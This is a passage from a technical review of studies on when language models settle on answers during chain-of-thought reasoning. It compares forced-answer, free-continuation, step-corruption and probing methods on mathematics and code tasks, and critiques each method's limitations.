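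The boundary positions are not evidence about precomputed answers, because Scalena and colleagues excluded most of the chains that could contain one. They dropped every chain where the model answered correctly before any reasoning, and every chain where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This makes sense for studying how reasoning helps, but it leaves only chains where the model's first forced answer is wrong. Gemma 4's 13% to 23% therefore describes problems that it could not answer without reasoning, and doesn't show how many others it could have answered immediately.

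The analysis also excluded chains in which two different answers began with the same token. If the final answer is 49 and an earlier guess is 420, both may start with the token "4", so the probability of that token does not distinguish between them. On AIME 2025, this affected 51 of Gemma 4's 90 chains, so its result is based on at most 39.

On the problems that such a filter removes, cutting a model's reasoning short can make it less accurate than letting it answer without reasoning. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compared versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from different stages of its training. On 100 sums of two- or four-digit numbers, an early version got 99% right without reasoning and the final version 98%. When Dalton supplied two thirds of a written chain of reasoning and then forced an answer, accuracy was 17% to 22%.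 With the complete chain, it was 89% to 96%.

A model that gives a wrong answer when forced to answer partway through its reasoning may still have been able to give the right one. Dalton suggests that an unfinished calculation draws the model towards partial results, such as the sum of one column, while the information needed for the full answer may still be present in its activations. On four- and six-digit sums, at most 19% of chains had reached a lasting correct answer by the halfway point. These answers settle late by the usual definition, even though the model could often have given them before it started reasoning.

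The written reasoning can also lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. On ten of the 100 sums, both versions answered correctly without reasoning, but the early version's chain ended in a wrong answer. When given these chains, the early version gave the wrong answer on all ten sums, and the final version gave it on seven.

### Forced answers and free continuations

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, also argue that forced answers come too late. In their view, a model can know the answer before it is able to state it on demand. They tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each with thinking mode on and off, and GPT-OSS 120B. They cut each chain at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length. At every cut, they forced an answer and separately let the model continue freely eight times. If r(f) is the share of continuations from point f that end in the correct answer,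 the settling point is

f* = min { f : r(f) ≥ θ }.

The threshold θ is 0.75 (six of the eight) for GPT-OSS and for Qwen3 in thinking mode, and 0.875 (seven of the eight) for Qwen3 with thinking mode off.

One MATH problem is to evaluate 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. The numbers form 50 pairs, (1 − 2), (3 − 4) and so on, and each pair equals −1, so the answer is −50. When forced to answer after the first tenth of its reasoning, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode gave 50, and its forced answers kept omitting the minus sign until 80% of the way through. All eight free continuations from that first point ended in −50.

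Over the whole test, 70% of problems met the threshold at the first cut, but only 34% of the forced answers at that cut were correct. The next table gives the average settling point on MATH-500 by difficulty level, as a percentage of the chain.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 13 | 20 | 23 | 29 | 32 |
| Qwen3-32B, not thinking | 32 | 28 | 35 | 45 | 51 |
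| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 18 | 23 | 26 | 30 | 33 |
| Qwen3-8B, not thinking | 31 | 39 | 42 | 58 | 63 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 22 | 26 | 33 | 40 | 48 |

In Wang and Zhu's summary, the point where the answer settles rises from 13% of the way through the reasoning on the easiest problems to 63% on the hardest, but those two figures come from different models. Within a single model, the rise is between 15 and 32 percentage points. The first cut was at 10%, so no value could be lower, and a figure of 13% means that the answer had settled by that cut on nearly all the easy problems.

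### What a free continuation measures

If a model reasons freely after its chain is cut, it also continues to compute. When the chain is cut before its first word, the model is attempting the whole problem. A correct answer after a short piece of reasoning therefore shows that the model can reach the answer from there, not that it already had the answer.

Results in the appendices of Wang and Zhu's paper support this reading. On the problems that Qwen3-32B could solve in thinking mode, it was right 87.6% of the time with no reasoning supplied and 89.0% with the first tenth supplied. In a smaller sample, 90% of continuations were correct when the model was given the first 2% of the chain, or about 60 tokens. Continuations from the first cut averaged 2,276 tokens, slightly more than the 2,163 that remained in the original chains.

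In another check, replacing 30% of the supplied tokens with random ones lowered success at the first cut only from 97.5% to 94.8%. Wang and Zhu take this as a sign that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state. A simpler explanation is that the model could solve these problems from the question alone.

The paper's second worked example asks for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))), where f(x) = 2ˣ. The successive values are 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the square root of the last is 256. The forced answer at the first cut was 4, but all eight continuations gave 256. The value 4 is the result of the second step, although the paper attributes it to the first, which gives 2. Perhaps the model had computed that far and did the remaining steps in the continuation. It did not need to know 256 at the cut to answer correctly all eight times.

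The rise with difficulty could have the same cause. If the supplied reasoning made no difference, a model that solves a problem in 95% of its attempts would get at least six of eight right, and so pass at the first cut, 99% of the time. If it solves the problem in 70% of its attempts, it would pass there only 55% of the time. Harder problems would then appear to settle later because the model solves them less reliably.

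The answer can still change after it first passes the threshold. For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, the share of correct continuations on MATH-500 fell from 81% at the halfway point to 68% at the last cut. Wang and Zhu suggest that later reasoning disturbs an answer the model could already reach. They also report that Qwen3-8B in thinking mode wrote the correct answer and then replaced it with a wrong one on 29 problems, so some text after a first correct answer affects the outcome.

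They explain the gap between the two tests by the prompt that forces the answer, which pushes the model away from the text it would normally write. To support this, they prove that

P_free(a*) − P_forced(a*) ≤ d_TV(P_free, P_forced).

The left side is the difference in the probability of the correct answer a*, and d_TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two ways of continuing assign to the same set of outcomes. The inequality holds whatever causes the gap, and would hold even if the forcing prompt were harmless and the free continuations succeeded only because they had more time to compute.

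When Qwen3-32B's reasoning was cut off at the same early point and the model had to answer immediately, its accuracy ranged from 5% to 41% across five ways of asking for the answer. Forced answering clearly misses some answers that the model could give right away, so it tends to put the settling point too late. Letting the model continue freely after the cut tends to put that point too early, because it counts answers that the model has yet to work out.

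### Corrupting one step

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how much individual steps affect the model's confidence, rather than when the answer appears. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Gemma-2-9B on 100 problems from each of three tasks: GSM8K, PrOntoQA and bracket matching. PrOntoQA asks for deductions from rules about invented categories, such as "All zumpus are impus." In bracket matching, the model tracks a string of opening and closing brackets and names the one that must come next.

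They corrupted one step of the reasoning, deleted all the steps after it and had the model answer. To measure confidence, they subtracted the model's score for the best wrong answer from its score for the correct one and divided by S, the typical spread of its scores:

LD = (ℓ_correct − ℓ_wrong) / S

NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

NLDD stands for normalised logit difference decay, where logits are the model's raw scores for possible next tokens. If the corruption reduces the lead of the correct answer from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. If the lead grows from 4 to 6, NLDD is −50, which means that the model became more confident of the correct answer. These are the averages:

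| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.7 | 96.1 | 61.5 |
| PrOntoQA | 20.6 | 84.3 | −52.5 |
| Bracket matching | 3.0 | 9.5 | 12.5 |

(The running text of the paper swaps Llama's and DeepSeek-Coder's scores on PrOntoQA. The values here follow its tables.)

Llama depends only weakly on its reasoning on PrOntoQA, since its score of 20.6 means that the correct answer kept about four fifths of its lead. Ye and colleagues still count it among the models that depend on their reasoning there, but DeepSeek-Coder is a much clearer case.

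Gemma got 99% of the PrOntoQA problems right and became more confident when the reasoning contained an error. The researchers conclude that it had computed the answer in advance and that the reasoning distracted it. This is plausible, since the prompt states every rule the model needs, but they did not test whether Gemma could answer without reasoning. The wording of the errors may also have contributed. Their printed example changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus". A negative sentence like this could make "False" more likely regardless of the logic, which would raise confidence on problems where "False" is correct.

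The low scores on bracket matching are hard to interpret. Gemma got none of the problems right, so its score cannot show that it knew the answers beforehand. The researchers say they kept only problems with correct answers, which is impossible in this case.

Ye and colleagues also report a "reasoning horizon" at 70% to 85% of the chain, after which steps contribute little. The horizon is the step whose corruption lowers confidence most. On PrOntoQA, however, that is the last of 16 steps for both Llama and DeepSeek-Coder, so there are no later steps that could be unnecessary. They acknowledge that the deletions also complicate the measure, because a small effect at one step may mean either that the model ignored it or that the earlier steps were already enough.

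An error does less harm when the model can continue reasoning after it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted one step in Gemma-2-9B's reasoning on GSM8K, removed the steps after it and let the model continue. Only 3.9% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, where the same model had to answer immediately from the corrupted text, an error on the same test removed 61.5% of its lead. A model that continues can return to the question and work from that instead.

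It is less clear how Gemma avoided the errors. Jia and Mu had a second model judge whether each successful continuation had ignored the wrong step or corrected it. The share classed as ignoring it ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions given to the judge. Their count of wrong answers does not depend on this distinction.

### Task difficulty or model family

Scalena and colleagues conclude that where the answer settles depends more on the model family than on task difficulty. Boppana and colleagues had found that answers settled early mainly on easy questions. Part of the disagreement arises because the studies kept different questions.

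Boppana and colleagues included questions that the model could answer immediately, but Scalena and colleagues removed them. This filter makes the tests more alike, because it removes more questions from an easy test than from a hard one and leaves those the model found difficult. None of the four tests Scalena and colleagues used consists mainly of recall questions, which narrows the range further. They also applied the filter to each model separately, so Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS 20B were not necessarily compared on the same problems.

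Another difficulty is that the settling point is measured as a share of the text, so it depends on how much the model writes afterwards. In Wang and Zhu's results for MATH-500, Qwen3-32B settles after 25% of its chain with thinking mode on and after 39% with it off. But the chains average 2,878 and 698 tokens respectively, so the answer settles after roughly 720 tokens with thinking mode on and 270 with it off. Gemma 4's boundary could likewise be early because the model spends a long time checking its answers, not because it finds them quickly.

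In Wang and Zhu's table, problem difficulty and the choice of model affect the settling point by about the same amount. Going from the easiest to the hardest level moves it by 15 to 32 points within a model, and the models differ by 19 to 31 points at the same level. The largest differences between models are between thinking mode on and off in the same network, not between model families. The stricter threshold used with thinking mode off exaggerates these differences. Wang and Zhu also left out problems that a model failed in all four of its full attempts, so their results do not cover the problems hardest for each model.

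Li and colleagues compared when the correct answer became readable with when it appeared in the text, using nine models and seven tests. They concluded that how closely the two agreed depended more on the task than on the model. Agreement averaged 0.27 on ProsQA, a planning task, and 0.78 on GPQA-Diamond, while their four main models did not differ significantly (p = 0.45). But the comparison between models pooled all seven tests, so the large differences between tests could have hidden differences between models, such as the wide gap between two sizes of Qwen2.5 on MMLU-Pro.

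The best evidence that models differ for reasons other than difficulty comes from Ye and colleagues. Llama and DeepSeek-Coder both solved all the PrOntoQA problems, but an error reduced the correct answer's lead by 21% in one model and 84% in the other. The task may still have been easier for one of them, because perfect scores cannot show differences in difficulty.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) offers a way to combine the two explanations. It defines a problem's difficulty for a particular model as the length of the shortest part of the model's reasoning that is enough for a correct answer. The same problem can then be easy for one model and hard for another, so some differences between model families become differences in difficulty. However, this measure cannot be used to test whether the answer settles later in harder problems, because the measure makes that true by definition.

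Jia and Mu avoid the circularity by measuring difficulty separately, by the model's ordinary accuracy on a test. The table shows that accuracy, followed by the percentage of corrupted chains that ended in a wrong answer. BBH stands for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks.

| Test | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 / 3.9 | 55.3 / 12.4 | 38.5 / 5.1 |
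| MMLU | 74.8 / 22.3 | 40.8 / 62.8 | 52.4 / 2.7 |
| BBH | 57.9 / 40.9 | 40.1 / 65.5 | 20.2 / 16.8 |

Gemma and Llama followed more errors on tests where they were less accurate. Llama, the weaker model, followed more errors than Gemma on every test. The pattern across tests also held when the kind of error stayed the same. Wrong numbers led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and in 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task from BBH.

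Accuracy doesn't fully explain how often the models followed errors. Llama answered 55% of GSM8K problems correctly and followed 12% of the errors, while Gemma answered 75% of MMLU questions correctly but followed 22%. Questions can also be difficult in this sense without requiring many steps. Among the MMLU subjects, Gemma followed the most errors (54%) on "global facts", which mainly tests recall, possibly because it had no firm answer of its own to weigh against the text.

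Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty. This figure does not settle the dispute over model families, because it comes from Gemma alone and compares the effect of difficulty with that of the type of error inserted. The difficulty levels are also whole tests in a fixed order, so they differ in subject and format as well as difficulty.

The distilled reasoning model is an exception. It had the lowest accuracy on GSM8K and BBH, yet on BBH and MMLU it followed far fewer errors than the other two models did. Jia and Mu think its training taught it to check its work. But they corrupted only the steps this model writes after its thinking block, by which point it may already have worked out the answer.

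## Writing and tracing code

The final answer to a mathematics problem is usually a number or a short expression, while in programming it may be a whole function. Two tasks are called coding. In one, the model writes a program that fits a description. In the other, output prediction, it reads a program and an input and states what the program returns.

### Long answers and short ones

Suppose the task is to write a function that finds the two closest numbers in a list. One solution compares every pair, and another sorts the list and compares only neighbours. Before writing anything, a model might decide to sort but not decide how to handle a list with a single number. Whether it already has the answer at that point depends on whether "the answer" means the method or code that passes the tests. Many different programs would pass, so a probe has no single target to predict.

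Direct answering also means something different in coding tasks, because a model told to write only code, with no explanation, can still compute in the code itself. A function of 100 tokens takes 100 forward passes, and each line can build on the lines above it.

Output prediction is more like the chains of equations. Take this program:

```
x = 3
for i in range(4):
    if x % 2 == 0:
        x = x // 2
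    else:
        x = 3 * x + 1
print(x)
```

Each round halves x if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. The value goes from 3 to 10, 5, 16 and 8, so the program prints 8. Although the answer is a single digit, each round needs the previous round's result even to choose the right branch, so tracing the program this way has a serial depth of at least four. A model that reasons in writing can write down 10, 5 and 16 along the way.

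The number of rounds in a loop does not always equal its serial depth. If the loop only added 2 in each of its four rounds, a model could compute 3 + 4 × 2 = 11 without tracing each round.

### Accuracy on HumanEval

HumanEval uses tests to decide whether a function is correct. Kurtulush had three models write each function directly, and then again after a chain of thought. These are the results in percent correct:

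| Model | Directly | With a chain of thought | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74.4 | 45.7 | −28.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8 | 61.0 | +9.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 62.2 | 85.4 | +23.2 |

Kurtulush considers the 28.7-point loss real but unexplained. Direct answers could be up to 256 tokens long, so the experiment really compares writing code immediately with explaining it first.

The scoring may have caused part of the loss. The scoring program ran the longest block marked as Python. If there was none, it attached the whole output to the start of the function. A model that explains first may write several blocks, including fragments and usage examples, and the longest may not be the solution. Unmarked code mixed with prose would usually fail to run. The smallest model may have formatted its code less consistently, which would explain why only its score fell. But the loss could also be real,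 for example if a weak model settled on a method in its explanation that it could not implement. Reading the failed outputs would help show how much of the loss came from the scoring.

The direct scores also look doubtful. Qwen-2.5-32B scored 12 points below the 7B model when it wrote code directly, although it did better on all four other benchmarks. The 256-token limit may have cut off some of its longer functions, which would exaggerate its gain from reasoning.

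An early draft gave the larger model a direct score of only 15.9% because the scoring program left special markers in the code, causing syntax errors. The corrected paper still reports that this model's direct accuracy falls from 28.6% to 17.7% and then to 0% as the code gets more deeply nested. These figures average 16% when weighted by the number of tasks, so they evidently predate the correction and are not evidence about serial depth.

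### When a solution becomes recoverable

Wang and Zhu applied free continuation to HumanEval with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each with thinking mode on and off. On average, the models could reliably reach a correct solution with 85% to 88% of the tokens still to come, compared with 52% to 75% on MATH-500. Wang and Zhu suggest that a model picks its algorithm early and spends most of the remaining tokens implementing it.

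These figures mean that the models passed the threshold at the first cut, 10% of the way through the text, on most of the tasks they could solve. As in mathematics, this may show only that they could solve the tasks from scratch, since a free continuation lets them write the entire program. Wang and Zhu tested the models without any of the earlier text on MATH-500, but not on HumanEval.

The models may also have known some of the solutions from training. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that a large part of HumanEval overlaps with training data. Forced answering would not show whether a model already knew a solution, because many functions would not fit into the 64 tokens that Wang and Zhu normally allow, and with a higher limit the model could compute while writing the code.

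Thinking mode lowered accuracy on HumanEval from 82.9% to 64.6% for Qwen3-32B and from 74.4% to 64.0% for Qwen3-8B. Wang and Zhu conclude that long reasoning spoils initially correct plans. Their evidence is that accuracy in thinking mode rose to about 78% when they stopped the reasoning as soon as six of eight continuations were correct. They count a continuation as correct if it passes the tests, so this rule uses information the model does not have. It also gives the model more attempts. In thinking mode, Qwen3-32B solved 84% of the tasks at least once in four tries, so extra attempts could account for the whole improvement.

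### The cost of thinking

The same model, Qwen3-32B, benefited from reasoning in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, October 2026), which ran the model five times with thinking on and five times with thinking off. The tests included HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro, which ask for a basic function and then a harder one that uses it, and BugsInPy, which contains real bugs from open-source Python projects.

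| Benchmark | Thinking off | Thinking on | Median thinking tokens | Runs with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro | 71.1% | 76.5% | 3,318 | 2 of 5 |
| MBPP Pro | 68.1% | 69.5% | 2,221 | 0 of 5 |
| BugsInPy | 3.5% | 7.9% | 3,469 | 4 of 5 |

With thinking on, the model fixed more than twice as many bugs, but it still failed to fix over 92% of the bugs. On MBPP Pro, it wrote more than 2,000 extra tokens per task, and the difference in score could be due to chance. Models that wrote more were not reliably more accurate. A 70-billion-parameter distilled model wrote about 1,450 thinking tokens per task on MBPP Pro and scored 65.7%, below Qwen3-32B with thinking off.

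The researchers also labelled 3,943 passages from 104 chains of thought. The labels describe what the text does and don't show how the model computes. When models wrote new functions, they planned the implementation in 43% of the passages and checked it in 34%. When they fixed bugs, they looked for the fault in 46% of the passages and checked a repair in only 5%.

In one case, a model used a 7,430-token chain of thought to write a 12-line function that finds the two closest numbers. It spent 1,541 tokens drafting code and 2,923 revising it. The complete function appeared 211 tokens before the end of the reasoning, and the model then repeated it as its answer.

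To find out how much of the reasoning a solution needs, Huang and colleagues cut stored chains short and had Qwen3-32B write the program from what was left, with thinking off. These are the results for its own chains on HumanEval Pro (the first figure comes from the separate runs without thinking):

| Share of the chain kept | None | 25% | 50% | 75% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 71.1% | 72.0% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 76.8% |

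They conclude that half of a chain can be removed without a significant loss. But accuracy rises steadily with the amount of text, and the first half provides only about half of the total gain. The drop from 76.8% to 74.2% is about four of the 164 tasks, too few for the test to detect. These results are more consistent with reasoning helping gradually than with the answer being settled early.

Cutting off the reasoning shortly after the first complete function removed 31% to 46% of the text on these two benchmarks. This lowered accuracy by 3 points for Qwen3-32B on HumanEval Pro and raised it by 1.3 points for QwQ-32B on MBPP Pro. So the first complete draft doesn't reliably indicate that the answer has settled.

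### Predicting what a program returns

The clearest evidence that models need to write out their steps to carry out a procedure comes from tasks simpler than real programs. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models answering without a chain of thought could complete no more than about six steps in one turn. These models included DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open models at the time. With written reasoning, the limit ranged from 120 steps for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2,176 for GPT-5.

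*The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) tested models on state machines, which move from one state to another by fixed rules. Models could not carry out two moves in one turn without reasoning. They did much better when they could write down the state after the first move.

The comparisons are weaker for ordinary code. The best-known test, CRUXEval, has 800 generated Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, combined problems from CRUXEval and other benchmarks with code from real projects. They divided the programs into 250 simpler and 250 more complex ones. The table shows the percentage of outputs each model predicted correctly, first with reasoning disabled (or set to low for GPT-5-mini) and then with it on.

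| Model | Simpler programs | More complex programs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.2 → 73.6 | 32.4 → 37.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.0 → 75.6 | 35.6 → 38.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.0 → 75.2 | 35.6 → 41.2 |

Reasoning mode helped more on complex programs, but the gains were small compared with those in mathematics. The models probably wrote out steps even with reasoning mode disabled, because the prompt told them to execute the program step by step and included an example with written reasoning. The experiment therefore compares more reasoning with less, and does not show that the models could predict outputs without writing out steps. A test of that would have to forbid the steps.

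Models can also predict a program's output by recognising the program instead of tracing it. Yang and colleagues made small changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", that altered the output. Older models often gave the output of the original version, as if they had recognised a familiar function and overlooked the change. Newer reasoning models were almost always right on both versions. The study did not test the same model with and without reasoning, so the improvement could come from other differences between the models.

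Training a model to trace programs does not necessarily make it better at repairing them. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on step-by-step records of program execution raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on CRUXEval from 44.6% to 73.9%. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, went from 18.6% to 18.4%.

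### Variable values inside the network

In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a model has to predict a program's output immediately. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B short Python programs whose answers were single digits. At every layer, they used a linear probe to test whether the correct answer could be read from the activations at the last token of the prompt. In a second test, they copied these activations into the model's run on a prompt that contained the question but not the code, then ran the remaining layers. If the model output the correct digit, the model itself could use the information in the activations.

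On average, the second test first succeeded about 11 layers after the probe did, so a probe can decode an answer well before the model can use it. The share of programs on which the model formed a usable answer and then gave it fell from 61.1% to 2.5% as the depth of function calls rose from one to three, and from 42.6% to 12.6% as the number of arithmetic steps rose from two to four.

Models often never formed a usable answer when function calls were deeper, whereas with more arithmetic they often formed one and then lost it in later layers.

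Some of these early answers may be lucky guesses. The probe gets one chance at each of 28 layers, and if it guessed one of ten digits independently each time, it would be right at least once on 95% of programs. Chen and colleagues report that their main findings held when they required correct answers at two or three layers in a row, but neighbouring layers have similar activations, so this check only partly rules out lucky guesses.

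The model reached a usable answer more often for loops than for programs that wrote out the same updates line by line. Both versions have the same serial depth, so the way a program is written must matter too.

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) tested whether the values of all variables could be read at once from a 12-layer transformer. The model performed well, but the best linear probe read 30.9% of the values correctly and got the complete set right only 8.9% of the time. Patching suggested that the model followed only the assignments relevant to the question, so a probe may fail to read a variable because its value isn't needed for the answer.

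Neither study tracked the values of variables through a written chain of thought, so the experiments with equation chains have no equivalent for programs.

### Looking for a chosen algorithm

Few studies have tested whether a model has chosen an algorithm before it starts to reason. Predicting whether its program will work is easier. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) predicted this from Qwen3-4B's hidden states before the first output token, with an AUC of 0.881 on 444 programming tasks. Removing the linear effect of prompt length lowered the AUC only to 0.842. But a probe can predict success from the difficulty of the task, without any information about the program the model will write.

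Nainani and Watts (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for a more limited kind of plan, in which a model chooses a later token in advance and writes towards it. On simple Python tasks, Gemma-2-2B sometimes planned this way and sometimes improvised, switching between the two even on similar tasks and from one token to the next.

*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) comes closest to testing for a chosen method. It labels chains of thought by whether the model derived its answer or enumerated possibilities, then tests whether a linear probe can predict the label from activations at seven positions, from the start of the reasoning to 1,500 tokens in. Some functions may nearly always lead to the same strategy, so a probe could often predict the label from the function alone. As a control, the paper shuffles the labels among responses to the same function,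 which preserves the link between function and label but breaks any link between the label and the individual response.

A probe for algorithms would need a similar control, because a request to find the two closest numbers may lead a model to sort the list almost every time. If the model sorts in only half of its runs on the same prompt, no probe can predict which runs those will be before the first word, because the activations up to that point are the same in every run. The runs diverge only when the program starts picking tokens at random, so on such a task the model chooses its algorithm while it writes.

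## Whether a probe reads the final answer or the next word

A probe that predicts a model's final answer partway through its reasoning may be detecting only the next word the model will write, rather than a decision. Suppose a puzzle asks which of five people has a key, and the model writes "Bruno was out of town" before it concludes that Dana has it. Just before the model writes "Bruno", its activations must contain the information needed to produce that name, even though Bruno is not its answer. The same is true just before it writes "Dana", so a probe that detected only the next name would appear at that point to have found the answer.

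Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, saw signs of this in Qwen3.5-4B. Their probe identified the answer 18% of the time, about chance, sixteen tokens before the model first named the answer in its conclusion. Accuracy was 39% four tokens before the name and 86% one token before, then fell to 39% two tokens after. To find out what such a probe detects, they tested positions where the next name and the final answer differ.

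### Two probes at one position

Most of the experiments used DecisionDepth, a synthetic task in which the model picks one of several candidates by working through chains of rules, chains of code names or ranges of values. Each candidate appears once in the problem, in the same role and at a random place, so no surface feature gives away the answer. With written reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the problems. Llama-3.1-8B solved 51.1% with reasoning and 17.8% without it, which is no better than guessing.

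Han and colleagues kept only the chains of thought that ended in the right answer. In each one, they took the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, provided the model had not yet named the right one. They then fitted two probes to the activations at that token. One predicts M, the candidate the model names next, and the other predicts F, its final answer. Both probes have the same form. They compare the activation vector x with a vector aₖ for each candidate and choose the candidate with the highest score

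sₖ = (Ux) · (Vaₖ),

where U and V are trained matrices that reduce each vector to four numbers.

The two probes have different chance levels. With K candidates, a blind guess at F is right 1/K of the time. M is never the right candidate at these positions, so a probe that could do no more than rule out the right candidate would already find M 1/(K − 1) of the time. With five candidates, that makes 20% for F and 25% for M. The researchers subtract each chance level, averaged over the problems, and compare what remains:

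Δ = [acc(M) − mean of 1/(K − 1)] − [acc(F) − mean of 1/K]

The table gives accuracies, with chance levels in brackets. A positive gap Δ means that the next mention is easier to read than the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the gap is (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186), or about 0.70. The values are medians over three training runs, so the gaps can differ slightly from those calculated from the other columns.

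| Model and task | Next mention | Final answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.511 |

The last row uses public puzzles about the order of five or seven objects. The model named a wrong object before the right one in only 61 of its reasoning chains on these puzzles. That was too few for the main test, so the row also includes positions after the model had named the answer.

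In Qwen3.5-4B, which has 32 layers, probes could already read the next mention with 91% accuracy at layer 20, while accuracy for the final answer stayed near chance at every layer tested. The result is therefore not limited to the last layer, where the need to predict the next word could explain it.

The final answer may still have been weakly present. Its score of 0.221 on 353 problems was 1.7 standard errors above chance, but the researchers required three. When they included positions after the model had named the right candidate, the sample grew to 883 problems and the score was 0.232, which passed that threshold.

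Llama-3.1-8B may also not have worked out the answer yet when it names a wrong candidate early in its reasoning, because it cannot solve DecisionDepth without writing. The experiment shows that a probe can read a candidate almost perfectly even when that candidate is not the model's answer, but it does not show that the next mention hides an answer the model already has.

### When the final answer is easier to read

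The same team found the opposite order on MMLU, the exam benchmark on which models often have their answer early. They ran Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on and used an attention probe like that of Boppana and colleagues. They tested every position in the thinking where the model would mention an option letter other than its final answer within the next 64 tokens. The table shows how much more accurate each probe was than always guessing the most common letter, over 467 questions.

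| Layer | Next mention | Final answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.230 | 0.628 | −0.398 |
| 31 | 0.173 | 0.576 | −0.403 |

The sizes of the two scores are hard to compare because the final answer stays the same throughout a chain, while the next letter mentioned keeps changing. A predictor that kept to the best single guess for each question would get every final answer right but only 58% of the next mentions. Other results still suggest that the probe finds the final answer. It exceeded its baseline by 0.402 before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it was not solving the questions itself.

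Han and colleagues cannot say what reverses the order, because they changed the model, the task, the positions, the kind of probe and the thinking mode together. They tried to separate two of these factors by running Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B on both tasks with the attention probe. On DecisionDepth, some of the probes for the next mention did not train properly. For Qwen3.5-4B, error on the training data fell for only 2 of 12 probes, and for Qwen3-8B, one probe at each layer ended with a larger error than it started with. They therefore report no accuracies for either model on DecisionDepth.

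They also warn against concluding from the failures that the information was absent. Their simpler probe had found the next mention in Qwen3.5-4B 97% of the time, though with thinking mode off.

On MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B showed the same order as Qwen3-8B, with a difference of −0.356 at layer 19. This result is exploratory because the researchers relaxed one of their checks after it had failed. If it holds, the order reverses within a single model, so the choice of model cannot fully explain the reversal. The task is a plausible cause, since MMLU questions mostly require recall and DecisionDepth answers have to be worked out, but the runs that could have tested this failed.

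### What older checks exclude

Researchers had worried about misleading probes well before they applied them to chains of thought. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe finds information in the activations or simply learns the task itself. Their probes labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

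| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network can memorise almost any labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the language model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control gives each word only one random label, whereas in real language a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, adds that it is unclear how to build such a control for properties of whole sentences, and the same difficulty applies to a model's final answer.

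A control can also test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes to recognise which activations from a chain of thought would lead to a correct answer if patched into another run. Activations from early positions did so more often than those from late ones, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. To check for this, they shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and retrained the probes. On average, the original probes' AUC was 0.28 higher for the Llama model and 0.26 higher for the Qwen model, so they were using information beyond position.

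Neither kind of control would detect a probe that reads the next word instead of the final answer, because the next word is in the activations and a probe can find it without memorising anything.

Training a probe on shuffled labels also tests whether the labels are predictable. On DecisionDepth, a probe trained on shuffled next mentions scored 0.144, below chance, as expected if the labels contain no pattern. With a distilled 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on multiple-choice questions, the shuffled probe scored 0.426 when chance was one third. The model tended to discuss the options in order, which made the next letter partly predictable. Han and colleagues therefore did not count this test as support, although probes scored much higher on the next option than on the final one (0.794 against 0.303).

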